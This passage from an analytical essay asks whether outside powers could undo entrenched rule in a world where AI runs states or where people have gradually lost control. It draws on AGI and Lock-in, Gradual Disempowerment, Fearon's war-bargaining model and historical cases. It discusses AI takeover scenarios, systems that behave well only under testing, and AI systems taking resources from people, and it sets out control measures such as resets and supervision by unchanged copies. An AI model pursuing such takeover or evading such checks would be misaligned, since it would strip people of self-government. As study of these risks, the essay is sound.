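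The true figure for a machine-run order might be lower still. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten civilisation mainly because they throw up dust, which can block sunlight for years and kill crops. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel until the sky cleared, and they would not catch biological diseases. They would have their own weaknesses. For example, a solar storm like the one in 1859 could damage power grids over much of the planet, though a careful operator could keep spare transformers.

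Even if a disaster did cripple the ruler, the survivors would still have to seize power themselves while short of food and shelter. If the machines could withstand the disaster better than people, the ruler might end up stronger relative to the population.

Settlers in space would come much closer to being an outside power that could reverse entrenched rule. A group that left Earth could build its own industry and, given enough time, its own weapons. It might also have a reason to return if its members still cared about the people they had left behind. A dominant institution would probably see the danger and stop unauthorised departures, or occupy the accessible parts of space first. The chance to found such a settlement therefore exists mainly before a unified order forms, and anyone living in space today still depends on supplies from Earth.

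Aliens are the one exception the paper fully concedes. An alien civilisation might be stronger than anything from Earth at first contact, and nobody could have prevented it from developing. However, the models the paper relies on suggest that contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour alien life. Aliens might destroy an entrenched ruler, but nobody knows why they would want to put humans back in charge.

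Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve it simply by ceasing to develop. To last billions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the ageing sun made the planet uninhabitable. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Their claims are about what would be technically possible if powerful people wanted it, and they say little about how likely anyone is to try.

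### Rulers with no enemy left to unite them

A world government might break up without outside help. The Roman historian Sallust thought something like this had happened to his own republic after it destroyed Carthage, its most dangerous rival, in 146 BC. Writing about a century later, he argued that fear of Carthage had kept Roman politicians in order, and that greed and ambition took over once that fear was gone. Within sixty years of the victory, a Roman general had marched his army on Rome.

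The economist Robin Hanson makes a broader argument in *Will World Government Rot?*. Old software becomes so tangled that programmers eventually throw it away and start again. Legal systems grow more complicated and harder to change, and older companies tend to grow more slowly. But industries with many competing firms keep improving, partly because new firms can replace old ones. Hanson fears that a world government would be more like a single ageing company than an industry. With less competition from outside, politicians would be freer to fight one another and use their offices to enrich themselves.

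He also notes that they would be freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves, so the same lack of competition could shorten or lengthen a world government's life. A rotten company goes bankrupt because customers can buy from somebody else, and programmers can write new software while the old version is still running. A decaying world government would have no competitor to replace it, so it might go on governing badly.

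Kant thought that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, and that a universal despotism would finally collapse into anarchy. The best evidence comes from large states with fairly weak neighbours. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, calculated how much of the time one state ruled a whole region. One state ruled all of China for about 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BC, with five interruptions. The figures were 87 percent of 1,617 years for Egypt and 84 percent of 1,201 years for Persia, with two interruptions each.

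Levine and Modica explain such long periods of unity with a mathematical model in which two societies compete for land. A society's chance of losing land depends on a ratio:

(outside strength + its own strength) / (outside strength + its rival's strength)

Geography protects the outsiders from both societies, and they are equally disruptive to each. Above a certain threshold, the chance of a loss falls exponentially as the ratio rises. Suppose one society holds all the land and has a strength of 10, and its defeated rival has none. If the outsiders also have a strength of 10, the ratio is 2. At a strength of 1 it is 11, and at 0.1 it is 101. As the outsiders' strength approaches zero, the ruling society becomes practically impossible to dislodge.

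This agrees with Caplan's conclusion, but partly because of how the model works. In it, a defeated society has no strength of its own, so it can hardly ever begin to recover without outsiders. The model also leaves out generals who turn against their own government. The historical evidence is suggestive but thin. Levine and Modica point out that Europe and India were seldom united and had stronger outsiders than China did. England had about 8 percent of continental Europe's population, while Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's. Yet the Mongols conquered all of China in the thirteenth century, so population is a poor measure of how dangerous an outsider is.

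A later paper by Levine and Modica, *Survival of the Weakest* (2022), links the strength of outsiders to how people are governed. They argue that when outsiders are weak, one state tends to dominate, and its military elite takes a large share of what others produce. Strong outsiders make it easier for several states to survive, but those states may be just as harsh, which Levine and Modica think was usual in India. Their examples show how a protected neighbour can help rebels. French troops and ships helped the American rebels win the decisive battle of their revolution. In 1994 Tutsi-led rebels who had found refuge in Uganda took power in Rwanda and ended the genocide there.

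The Chinese figures give a rough idea of how often a very large state breaks up. Five interruptions in about 1,600 years of unity is a risk of about 0.3 percent a year. A world government with that risk would last a little over 300 years on average and would have about a 5 percent chance of reaching a thousand. Foreign armies contributed to some of the Chinese collapses, so the purely internal risk was probably lower. However, the figure leaves out rebellions that removed China's rulers but left the country united.

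Some of the break-ups had domestic causes. The Han dynasty had ruled China for most of four centuries when a peasant uprising began in AD 184. The generals who raised armies to suppress it then fought one another, and by the 220s their successors had divided the country into three states. This break-up could have begun even if China had had no foreign enemies.

When a unified order splits, some of its parts may become outsiders to the rest. The Mongol empire was the strongest military power of its day, but after its ruler Möngke died in 1259, his brothers fought over the succession. Within a few years, the Mongols who ruled the steppe north of the Black Sea were allied with Egypt against the Mongols who ruled Persia. A split like this restores the separate bases and armies that an intervention needs. But this one did little for the people under Mongol rule, and Russian princes paid tribute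 for another two centuries.

### Whether the machines would stay loyal

*AGI and Lock-in* answers these examples by arguing that a state built from AI systems with a single shared goal would have nobody like the Han generals and the Mongol princes, who had ambitions of their own. If distant parts of the state came to disagree, they could settle the matter by a procedure fixed in advance. This argument holds only if developers can make AI systems loyal enough and keep them that way.

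The Stalins in MacAskill's army might not cooperate. Finnveden and his co-authors warn that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. Stalin had many of his closest colleagues killed, and it is hard to imagine copies of him agreeing on which one should be in charge. Partly for this reason, they expect a lasting institution to rely on newly designed AI systems instead of copied people.

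They accept that nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably. But they think the problem would be easier for a dominant institution than for a company racing its competitors. The institution could use AI of roughly human ability, spend years studying each system and ban anything more powerful. It could accept slow or expensive AI because no rival would be building something better.

Even a loyal system might change as it learned about the world. The institution could guard against this by resetting its systems often, having several of them decide important questions by majority vote, and using unchanged copies to supervise the more experienced ones. These checks could still miss a system that behaves well in every test and badly only in a situation the testers could not simulate. The paper's main uncertainty about outside attacks on such an institution is cybersecurity, since one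 hack might cause worldwide damage if power were highly centralised.

As a last resort, the institution could stop technological and philosophical progress so that its AI systems rarely met anything new. Earlier rulers could not safely do this. Japan's government managed without modern weapons until the American fleet arrived, and the Soviet Union had to keep sending people like Yakovlev abroad. With no outsiders, a world government could halt progress indefinitely, which would also make it easier to keep its AI systems loyal.

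Doubts about AI's loyalty reduce the danger by less than one might expect. Suppose there is a one in five chance that AI can hold the risk of the order falling from within to 0.01 percent a year, and that the risk otherwise stays at 1 percent. Without outsiders, the order would still have about an 18 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, nearly all of it from the case in which AI stays loyal. These odds are invented, but the results are similar whenever the chance of very loyal AI is more than tiny.

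Disloyal machines might not help the population either. If a ruler's AI systems turned against him, they would probably be pursuing their own goals. Finnveden and his co-authors think that if alignment fails, the most likely result is a world governed by misaligned AI. Everyone else would then lose power along with the ruler.

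## When many states remain but people have lost control in all of them

The Soviet army that reached Berlin in 1945 was beyond Hitler's control and strong enough to help destroy his regime. But it also served a dictatorship, and eastern Germans soon lived under a new one. To return power to a population, an intervener must be outside the regime's control and must also answer to people who want that population to govern itself, or at least to a ruler who does.

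No state in a uniform order would meet this test, because people would have lost control in all of them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives the best-known account of how this could happen in so many countries without anyone conquering them.

### How institutions could stop needing people

Economies and governments serve people tolerably well today, partly because people steer them on purpose by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and his co-authors think a more important reason is that these institutions need human work and cooperation to function at all. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

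When the paper appeared, workers' share of American national income had stayed near 60 percent for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70 percent of the economy. Firms paid people, who spent the money, so firms had to make things people wanted. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved into other jobs. AI could take over nearly all work that requires thought, including most new jobs. People would then lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what firms produce. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to companies that did not.

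Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who treats people too badly risks a mutiny, because his soldiers come from the same population. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did the policing, a government would have less reason to educate people or listen to them.

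Something similar happens in rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but exaggerates when it describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments have spent a lot of their oil money on public jobs, housing and health care. Their citizens are much better off than Venezuelans but cannot vote their rulers out.

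Kulveit and colleagues would call a condition like this relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence. Under absolute disempowerment, people would struggle even to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy.

Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produced and passed on much of the culture, harmful ideas could keep spreading no matter how badly their human followers fared. One such idea might be that people should hand over their remaining power as quickly as possible.

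Using one of these institutions to repair another could make matters worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people who had once supported the state would then depend on it. People as a whole could lose influence in this way even if every AI system did what its user asked and none rebelled or deceived anyone.

### Rivalry as a cause of the loss

Competition would push all states to replace officials with AI, because a country that kept human officers, planners and regulators might fall behind one that gave their jobs to faster AI systems. Kulveit and his colleagues warn that if some countries held back, the most powerful economies might be in the states where people had the least power. They quote a 2024 article by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people.

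Suppose two rival governments would both like to keep people in charge, but each fears falling behind. Each does best if it hands control to AI while the other holds back, and worst if it holds back alone. Each is better off handing over control whatever the other does, so both do, even though both would prefer that neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that deal with each other repeatedly can sometimes escape it, if each can see what the other is doing and respond.

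Fang finds in Kant the argument that a ruler with rivals has to leave people some freedom because he may need the wealth they create. Competition between states rewards strength, and it has often helped people because armies and treasuries depended on them. But if a state's strength came from machines, the same competition would favour states that spent less on people and consulted them less.

Military systems may be an exception. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems. A government has a selfish reason to want this, because an enemy's machine might start a war by mistake. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Rivals could therefore protect human authority over one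 another's nuclear weapons, if inspectors could tell whether the officer in charge was free to refuse to launch. They would have much less reason to care who ran one another's courts or tax offices.

### Orwell's three superstates

The novel *1984* (Orwell, 1949) contains the classic picture of a world with many rulers' armies and no rescuers. Three superstates, Oceania, Eurasia and Eastasia, have divided most of the planet between them. A forbidden book inside the novel explains how they work, and it lists four ways in which a ruling group can fall:

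- a foreign power conquers it;
- it governs so badly that the masses revolt;
- it allows a strong and discontented middle group to form;
- it loses its own confidence and willingness to govern.

Usually several of these causes work together, and Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* claims that a ruling class able to guard against all four would stay in power permanently. In the novel, no superstate can conquer another, even with the third as an ally. A revolt by the masses is not a danger either, because people who cannot compare their lives with anyone else's never learn that they are oppressed. The remaining dangers come from the elite and the people just below it, so the Party watches its own members far more closely than it watches the poor.

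The superstates in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* are always at war, but they fight only over distant border regions and never risk serious defeat. The fighting uses up goods that might have made people comfortable and educated, and it makes absolute rule seem necessary for survival. The three regimes are almost identical, and they hold one another up "like three sheaves of corn". The Party also forbids ordinary citizens to meet foreigners, because they might discover that foreigners are much like themselves. But unlike the East Germans who fled to West Germany in 1989, a citizen of Oceania who escaped to Eurasia would find the same kind of government there.

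In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the rulers are secure because real competition between states has stopped. In earlier times, a state that believed its own lies would build bad guns and lose its wars. The superstates cannot lose, so they can let farming go back to horse-drawn ploughs and make people believe whatever the Party likes. Kulveit and colleagues describe nearly the opposite situation, in which competition is so fierce that no government dares to keep people in charge. Rivals help a population most between these extremes, when they frighten its rulers and those rulers need free and prosperous people to keep up.

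In a series of posts on Econlib in 2021, Caplan wrote that the account of nuclear weapons was the least plausible part of the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the novel, the great powers drop hundreds of atomic bombs and then all stop without any agreement. Caplan doubted that leaders fanatical enough to begin such a war would be calm enough to end it, since the first to suggest a ceasefire would probably look like a traitor. He also rejected Orwell's claim that the superstates leave one another's heartlands alone because they could not absorb the inhabitants, since Oceania already includes all of the Americas and Eurasia stretches from Portugal to the Bering Strait.

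He also does not believe that poverty keeps people obedient. He thinks totalitarian governments survive by making people afraid of vicious enemies abroad. If he is right, each regime depends even more on its rivals, which strengthens the comparison with sheaves of corn.

Caplan's more damaging objections are about what happens inside each superstate. In another Econlib post, he argues that power struggles within the ruling Inner Party would be enough to destabilise Oceania, and that ambitious politicians would exploit ethnic divisions, which helped break up the Soviet Union despite seven decades of propaganda about a common Soviet identity. He expects later leaders to lose faith because people who pretend to be fanatics to get ahead outnumber real fanatics by at least ten to one, by his estimate on Econlib.

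If he is right, three human dictatorships could not prop one another up forever. But these weaknesses all depend on people holding the important positions, so they would matter much less in states run by loyal AI systems.

He thinks Orwell was nearly right on one point. No country now invades a nuclear power, so North Korea's rulers can ignore foreign opinion about how they treat their people. In a uniform order, even a government that wanted to free its neighbour's population would face the same obstacle.

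### One country that holds out

A more hopeful possibility is that one country keeps people in charge while the others do not, and later helps those others. It would have to stay strong enough to survive, keep its own citizens in control until it could help, and still want to help then. The people it hoped to free would also have to be able to govern themselves again.

Such a country could still use AI. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. Citizens could let AI systems run the ports and power stations and still decide for themselves who governs, what to tax and when to go to war.

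In the long run, a country that keeps people in charge would fall further behind if doing so slowed its growth slightly every year than if it caused a large one-time loss of output. Suppose two countries start out equal. If one loses a fifth of its output and both then grow at the same rate, its economy will remain 80 percent as large as its rival's. But if it grows by 5 percent a year and the rival by 7 percent, its economy will be 83 percent as large after ten years, 39 percent after fifty and 15 percent after a hundred. Nuclear weapons might still protect the smaller country from invasion, but they would not enable it to free people in other countries.

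Tokugawa Japan is a rough test of how long a country can hold back from a powerful technology. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using thousands of them. The Tokugawa family won the civil wars in 1600. In the 1630s its government shut out most foreigners and forbade its subjects to travel abroad, and it limited gun-making to a few workshops. Historians dispute how completely the Japanese gave up guns, since lords kept old ones in their arsenals and farmers used them to scare off animals. But the country largely stopped improving its guns for about two centuries.

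The sea protected Japan, and no strong power wanted badly enough to force its way in. The government knew that foreigners were getting stronger. Dutch merchants at Nagasaki told it about events abroad, including Britain's victory over China in 1842, and in 1852 the Dutch warned that an American fleet was coming. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in July 1853, Japan still had nothing to match their guns. The government signed a treaty the next year. It also built shore batteries, ordered modern ships and brought in Dutch officers to train a navy.

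This was too late to save the regime. In 1868 two domains that had bought Western rifles led an alliance that overthrew it. The new rulers adopted the slogan "rich country, strong army", and in 1873 they began conscripting young men, which set off riots in many rural areas. The constitution of 1889 let only about 1 percent of the population vote. By 1895 Japan had defeated China and taken Taiwan.

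Perry came to Japan for harbours, coal and better treatment of shipwrecked sailors, and his government had no plan to give ordinary Japanese a say in how their country was run. His arrival pushed Japan to become stronger, and some of the resulting changes were good for ordinary people. The new government made schooling compulsory and let people choose their occupations, partly because a strong state in the 1870s needed literate workers and soldiers. A country facing AI-run rivals would be under similar pressure, but it might not need its people in order to become strong.

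Tokugawa Japan was not a free country, so it is comparable only in having held back from a technology. Its history suggests that a country can do this for a long time if no strong power comes near. A country surrounded by AI-run states might have far less time, because those states could improve their weapons much faster than nineteenth-century navies did.

### Whether people could notice and stop it

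The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose power if AI systems were aligned. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he argues that people could stop earning wages and still own land, companies and shares, with AI systems investing on their behalf. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. He also doesn't see why competition would force owners to give up their property. An owner could let AI systems make as much money as possible without supervision and still decide how to spend it. If a human-run country did the same, people could stay in charge at little cost, and the country might remain rich enough to defend itself.

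Jan Kulveit answered in *Also very rough response* that formal authority can become empty. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much they collect or how the government spends it. AI systems in a ministry might likewise serve the ministry instead of the person nominally at its head. Another commenter objected that English kings had not drifted out of power. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this. This is a good objection because it makes the history look more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss. But it also suggests that once force has settled who rules, the rest of the power can change hands quietly.

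They also disagreed about property. Kulveit thinks people would depend more on the state if they lived off investments or tax-funded payments. Davidson asked why, since the state already enforces all property rights today. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve.

Aligned AI could also help people resist. Davidson points out that a few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong reason to agree on limits. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a few people gaining extreme power or misaligned AI causing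 a catastrophe.

In a separate comment, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* was less confident about these leaders. Some might accept a bargain that kept them rich and powerful for a hundred years and let their AI systems take over afterwards, and each leader who accepted would put pressure on the rest. People might also have trouble judging how far to trust their advisers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, examines cases in which relying on an assistant distorts someone's picture of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. It warns that teams of people and AI affected in this way might still outcompete people working without AI. Even accurate warnings may not be enough, as the Tokugawa government found in 1853.

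Davidson is more optimistic, but he accepts that wealth and authority could become concentrated in a few people's hands, which would leave most people without power. If that happened in every country, nearly everyone would live under the same kind of order, though one with human rulers. Some of those rulers might have scruples or want allies abroad, so outside help would be more likely than in a world that no human directed. But they would have little practical need for their own people or those of other countries.

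*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when one side no longer needs the other. If AI systems do not care about people, institutions can protect people only while

AI's dependence on people + AI's cost of conflict > the share of resources people need

Suppose people need 10 percent of all resources. If AI systems would lose 4 percent without human labour and another 8 percent in a conflict, they would lose more than the 10 percent they could take, so they do better to leave people their share. If human labour becomes worthless and they would lose only 3 percent in a conflict, they do better to take it. The model also applies when a few people control the AI and everyone else depends on them. Strong institutions can increase the losses from conflict, but then the outcome depends on whether those who enforce the rules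 care about people.

Another reason for hope, according to the economist Tyler Cowen, is that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude against people. He predicts "checks and balances forever" in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Mowshowitz replies that people could lose control without any collusion. Checks and balances among humans have done nothing for monkeys, which survive largely because humans want them to. Likewise, AI-run states might keep one another from conquering the world without giving people any say.

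Governments could also act early, while they still need their citizens. *Token Taxes* proposes that legislatures tax the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. The tax would be based on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Norway's experience gives some support for acting early. Norway was already a well-established democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969, and it remained one after the money arrived. But Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the state, so their experience doesn't show what happens when a government does not need its citizens.

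Mowshowitz doubts that governments could enforce such taxes and rules across borders, because countries that refused them would have an advantage. Kulveit and his co-authors support progressive taxes on AI revenue and human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

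*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But if governments decayed badly enough to disrupt power supplies or chip factories, AI progress could stall, and people might recover some of their bargaining power.

Countries would probably also lose control at different times. Davidson thinks a gradual process would give people time to understand and respond to the problem, with AI's help. Mowshowitz mentions an estimate of five to ten years for the whole process, and he thinks the point of no return could come sooner. Until then, countries where people still governed themselves could help the others, though each would be under growing pressure to give its own AI systems more control.

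## Whether rival AI systems would free people or divide the world

If AI systems ran every major state, some of those systems might still be enemies. One could then attack another, much as the Allies attacked Hitler's government. Whether an attack helped the people living under the other system would depend on the attacker's goals, and the two systems might never fight.

### What a rival would have to want

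A rival AI system could use whatever data centres, power stations and chip factories the ruling system did not control as a base, and build weapons there to intervene. But if both systems ran on the same software, one flaw could let the ruling system into its rival's machines. A government that feared the rival might also sabotage it early on.

The right motive is a harder condition to meet. Suppose system A rules a population and system B is its rival. If B is aligned with people, meaning it reliably tries to let them govern themselves, it has a motive to free A's subjects. If B merely opposes A, it aims to take what A has, including control of the population. Even if we knew that developers had aligned B with their own goals, we would not know whether B would free people, because the developers might work for a dictator who wanted A's land.

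The last condition is that someone inside can take power back. To do that, people might need help relearning how to govern, and a system that merely opposed A would have no reason to give them that help.

If B needed human help against A, it would promise people freedom whether or not it meant to grant it.

### Why rivals might divide the world

Wars destroy things both sides want, so in principle two opponents can find a division that leaves both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon turned this idea into a simple model of bargaining and asked what stops rational leaders from reaching such a deal.

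Let everything that A and B dispute have a total value of 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would cost the two sides *c*A and *c*B. A can therefore expect *p* − *c*A from a war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*B. A peaceful split that gives A a share *x* is better for both if

*p* − *c*A < *x* < *p* + *c*B

Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, so it prefers any share above that. B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it would accept A having up to 0.7. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than fighting. The width of this range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from fighting.

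The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. Fearon thinks these assumptions fit most disputes between states, with Hitler as a possible exception to the first. They might fit some AI systems badly. A system that saw no value in anything less than total control would prefer a 60 percent chance of everything to a guaranteed 60 percent share.

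Two rival AI systems would bargain over land, energy and computing power, and the people they rule would matter only if one of the systems valued or needed them. If neither did, the systems would probably agree that each should keep control of its own territory and population, like the three superstates in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### What human help would be worth

People might be able to offer B something, such as sabotage behind A's lines. Suppose this raised B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.45. B could then expect 0.35 from a war instead of 0.3, and the deals acceptable to both sides would shift to those giving A between 0.45 and 0.65. B would therefore give up at most 0.05 for the help.

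People could perhaps get better terms by negotiating with both sides. If they would otherwise help A, cutting B's chance of winning to 0.35, their support would be worth 0.1 to B. Even 0.05 of a very rich world might keep everyone in comfort. But once B had won the war, it would have little reason to keep its word, and people who had been too weak to defeat A alone could hardly force it to.

B might also use the alliance only to threaten A into giving it better terms, then drop its human allies. Iran treated Iraq's Kurds this way. In the early 1970s the Shah armed a Kurdish rebellion in northern Iraq, with secret American help. When Iraq conceded the river border he wanted in March 1975, he cut off the supplies, and the rebellion collapsed within weeks.

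### Tlaxcala's bargain with Spain

In the fall of the Aztec empire, the outside ally did win. In 1519 Tlaxcala was a small independent state in central Mexico, surrounded by Aztec territory. It had endured decades of intermittent war and an Aztec trade embargo. When Hernán Cortés arrived with a few hundred Spaniards, the Tlaxcalans fought him, lost and then joined him. In a letter reproduced in Fitch (2004), Cortés wrote that the alliance began when a Tlaxcalan commander came with about fifty leading men and asked to enter the Spanish king's service. Cortés was writing to that king, so he had a reason to present an alliance as a submission.

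The Tlaxcalans helped the Spaniards survive after the Aztecs drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520, and fought beside them to capture the city the next year. The victory removed the Tlaxcalans' old enemy, but Tlaxcala became a province of the Spanish empire. Franciscan friars settled there in 1524, and their campaign against the old religion led to the deaths of several native priests and nobles, including some who had been prominent in the war against the Aztecs.

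Nobody wrote down what Cortés had promised. In a 1562 petition to Philip II, Tlaxcala's leaders claimed that Cortés had offered them several towns and freedom from tribute, the tax that native communities paid to the Crown, and complained that they had received neither (Díaz Serrano, 2012, *La República de Tlaxcala ante el rey de España*). They may have embellished the story. Gibson notes in *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* that they seem to have told the king nothing about their battles against the Spaniards in 1519. Smith (2019) writes in *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala* that only a few conquistadors supported their account of the promises.

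The Crown did make promises of its own, with mixed results.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tlaxcala would always belong directly to the Crown (1535) | The Crown renewed this in 1541 and confirmed it in 1563 |
| Native nobles would keep their own government | Their council was strong around 1550 but failing by 1600 |
| Limits on Spanish ranches (1550) | These had little effect, and land grants to Spaniards multiplied |
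| No compulsory labour outside the province | Tlaxcalans still had to work on projects such as Puebla's cathedral |
| Freedom from tribute (formally granted in 1585) | Gibson found that the exemption never took effect |
| City titles and coats of arms (1535 and 1563) | Tlaxcala received them |

The promise of direct rule by the Crown was valuable because elsewhere the Crown assigned native communities to individual Spaniards, who could demand tribute and labour from them. Tlaxcala's nobles also had some success in getting the viceroy to restrain settlers from nearby Puebla. But Gibson considers many of the famous privileges merely honorific.

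His account of the decline fits the bargaining model fairly well. Around 1550 the native population was still large and Spaniards were few. By 1600 the native population was far smaller, and there were many more Spaniards and people of mixed descent. The council could no longer pay the tribute it owed, its officials went to jail, and local government stopped for months. In the early seventeenth century the governors were of mixed descent, and many were not from Tlaxcala. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* records that the people of Tlaxcala kept reminding the Crown of their services in later centuries.

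Tlaxcala was independent before the Spaniards came, so it had more to lose than a population already under AI rule. But it also had advantages that such a population might lack. Spain needed farmers, builders and soldiers, and in 1591 it sent Tlaxcalan families to settle its dangerous northern frontier. The Spanish king was also supposed to honour a promise made in his name. An AI system that had no use for human labour and did not treat such promises as binding would have less reason to keep even the ones that Spain kept.

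### When rivals fail to agree

Opponents sometimes fail to reach a deal and go to war instead. Fearon attributes most of these failures between rational states to hidden information or to promises that neither side can trust.

Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.6, while B thinks it would win with probability 0.7. A will accept no less than 0.5 of the prize and B no less than 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole. Each could describe its forces to the other, but it would gain by exaggerating, so the other would have little reason to believe it. An honest account of its plans would help the enemy prepare.

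Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not prove its strength to the Russians without giving away some of its advantage. Russia therefore refused to make real concessions, and Japan attacked.

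A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did, and fighting would do each side harm equal to 10% of what is at stake. A would need at least 65% of the stakes not to attack, and B would need at least 45%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so no split gives both sides enough, even though both would be better off with a peaceful split that somebody could enforce. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would rather live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot first. AI systems might face the same problem if a surprise cyberattack could disable an opponent's weapons.

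Fearon doubts that an advantage from striking first often causes war by itself, since European governments had lived in peace with much the same weapons before July 1914. But a large advantage narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other disagreements more dangerous.

Fast progress in AI could also give a rival that is falling behind a reason to start a war. Suppose B expects A's chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.9 within a year. A could then expect 0.8 of the prize from a war, so B could not count on keeping more than 0.2. B expects 0.3 from fighting now. A could promise to leave B a larger share permanently, but nothing would hold A to that promise once it was stronger. If most of the prize lay in the future, B might prefer to fight immediately.

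A war between AI systems A and B might give the people under A a chance to escape or organise, but it might also kill a great many of them. If B merely opposed A, B's victory could leave the whole world under one ruler.

### Treaties that AI systems enforce

Fearon's gunslingers could live in peace if they had a reliable sheriff. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that AI could fill this role. Groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise between those values, then give the systems enough military power to enforce it.

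MacAskill proposes something similar for pairs of countries in his essay for Forethought. Each country would build its military and police AI to uphold a treaty, and each would need to verify that the other had done so. This would require a far better understanding of how an AI system's inner workings determine its behaviour. MacAskill thinks it is possible in principle and that both sides would probably want some such treaties to avoid the losses of war.

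In the surprise-attack example, such a treaty could make a first strike impossible, so that deals between 0.5 and 0.7 would be possible again. It could also solve the problem of A's growing strength if it covered A's future weapons as well as its present ones. Inspections might also reduce the hidden information, since each side would learn much about the other's forces.

This could end wars between AI systems, and with them the chance that one system would free another's subjects. Human governments break or reinterpret their agreements. After expelling Idi Amin's troops from Tanzania, the Tanzanian army went on to Kampala in 1979 and drove him out, even though the charter of the Organisation of African Unity forbade its members to interfere in one another's internal affairs. Military AI built to uphold that charter might have stopped at the border.

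Strong defences could also make a division last without a treaty. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found ways around them, but MacAskill thinks defenders might have a permanent advantage in conflicts between star systems. Whoever settled a star system first could then keep it indefinitely, and so could a ruler its inhabitants wanted to remove.

People could also use the same technology to protect themselves. Tlaxcala's leaders had no way to make Spain keep its word, but people who still had something B needed could ask B to build enforcing systems before they helped it. These systems could guarantee basic rights and regular elections. Finnveden and his co-authors think some permanent guarantees might be good if they left room for change through democratic voting or moral reflection. But people would have to confirm that the systems really had these goals,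 and B might be the only party with the expertise to check.

### How different AI systems are from one another

People in this position might ask another developer's AI system to examine B. They would also hope that B did not share whatever flaw had turned A against them. The value of the examination and the chance that B is sound both depend on how independent AI systems are of one another.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even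 when they came from different companies. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a strong model is likely to fail mainly where one wrong answer is especially tempting or the answer key is mistaken. Even so, the agreement makes a second model's opinion less useful. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted errors that it would have made too.

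They also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 3 applicants in 1,000 would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model instead, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but the experiment shows how a person could turn to many institutions and get the same answer from all of them.

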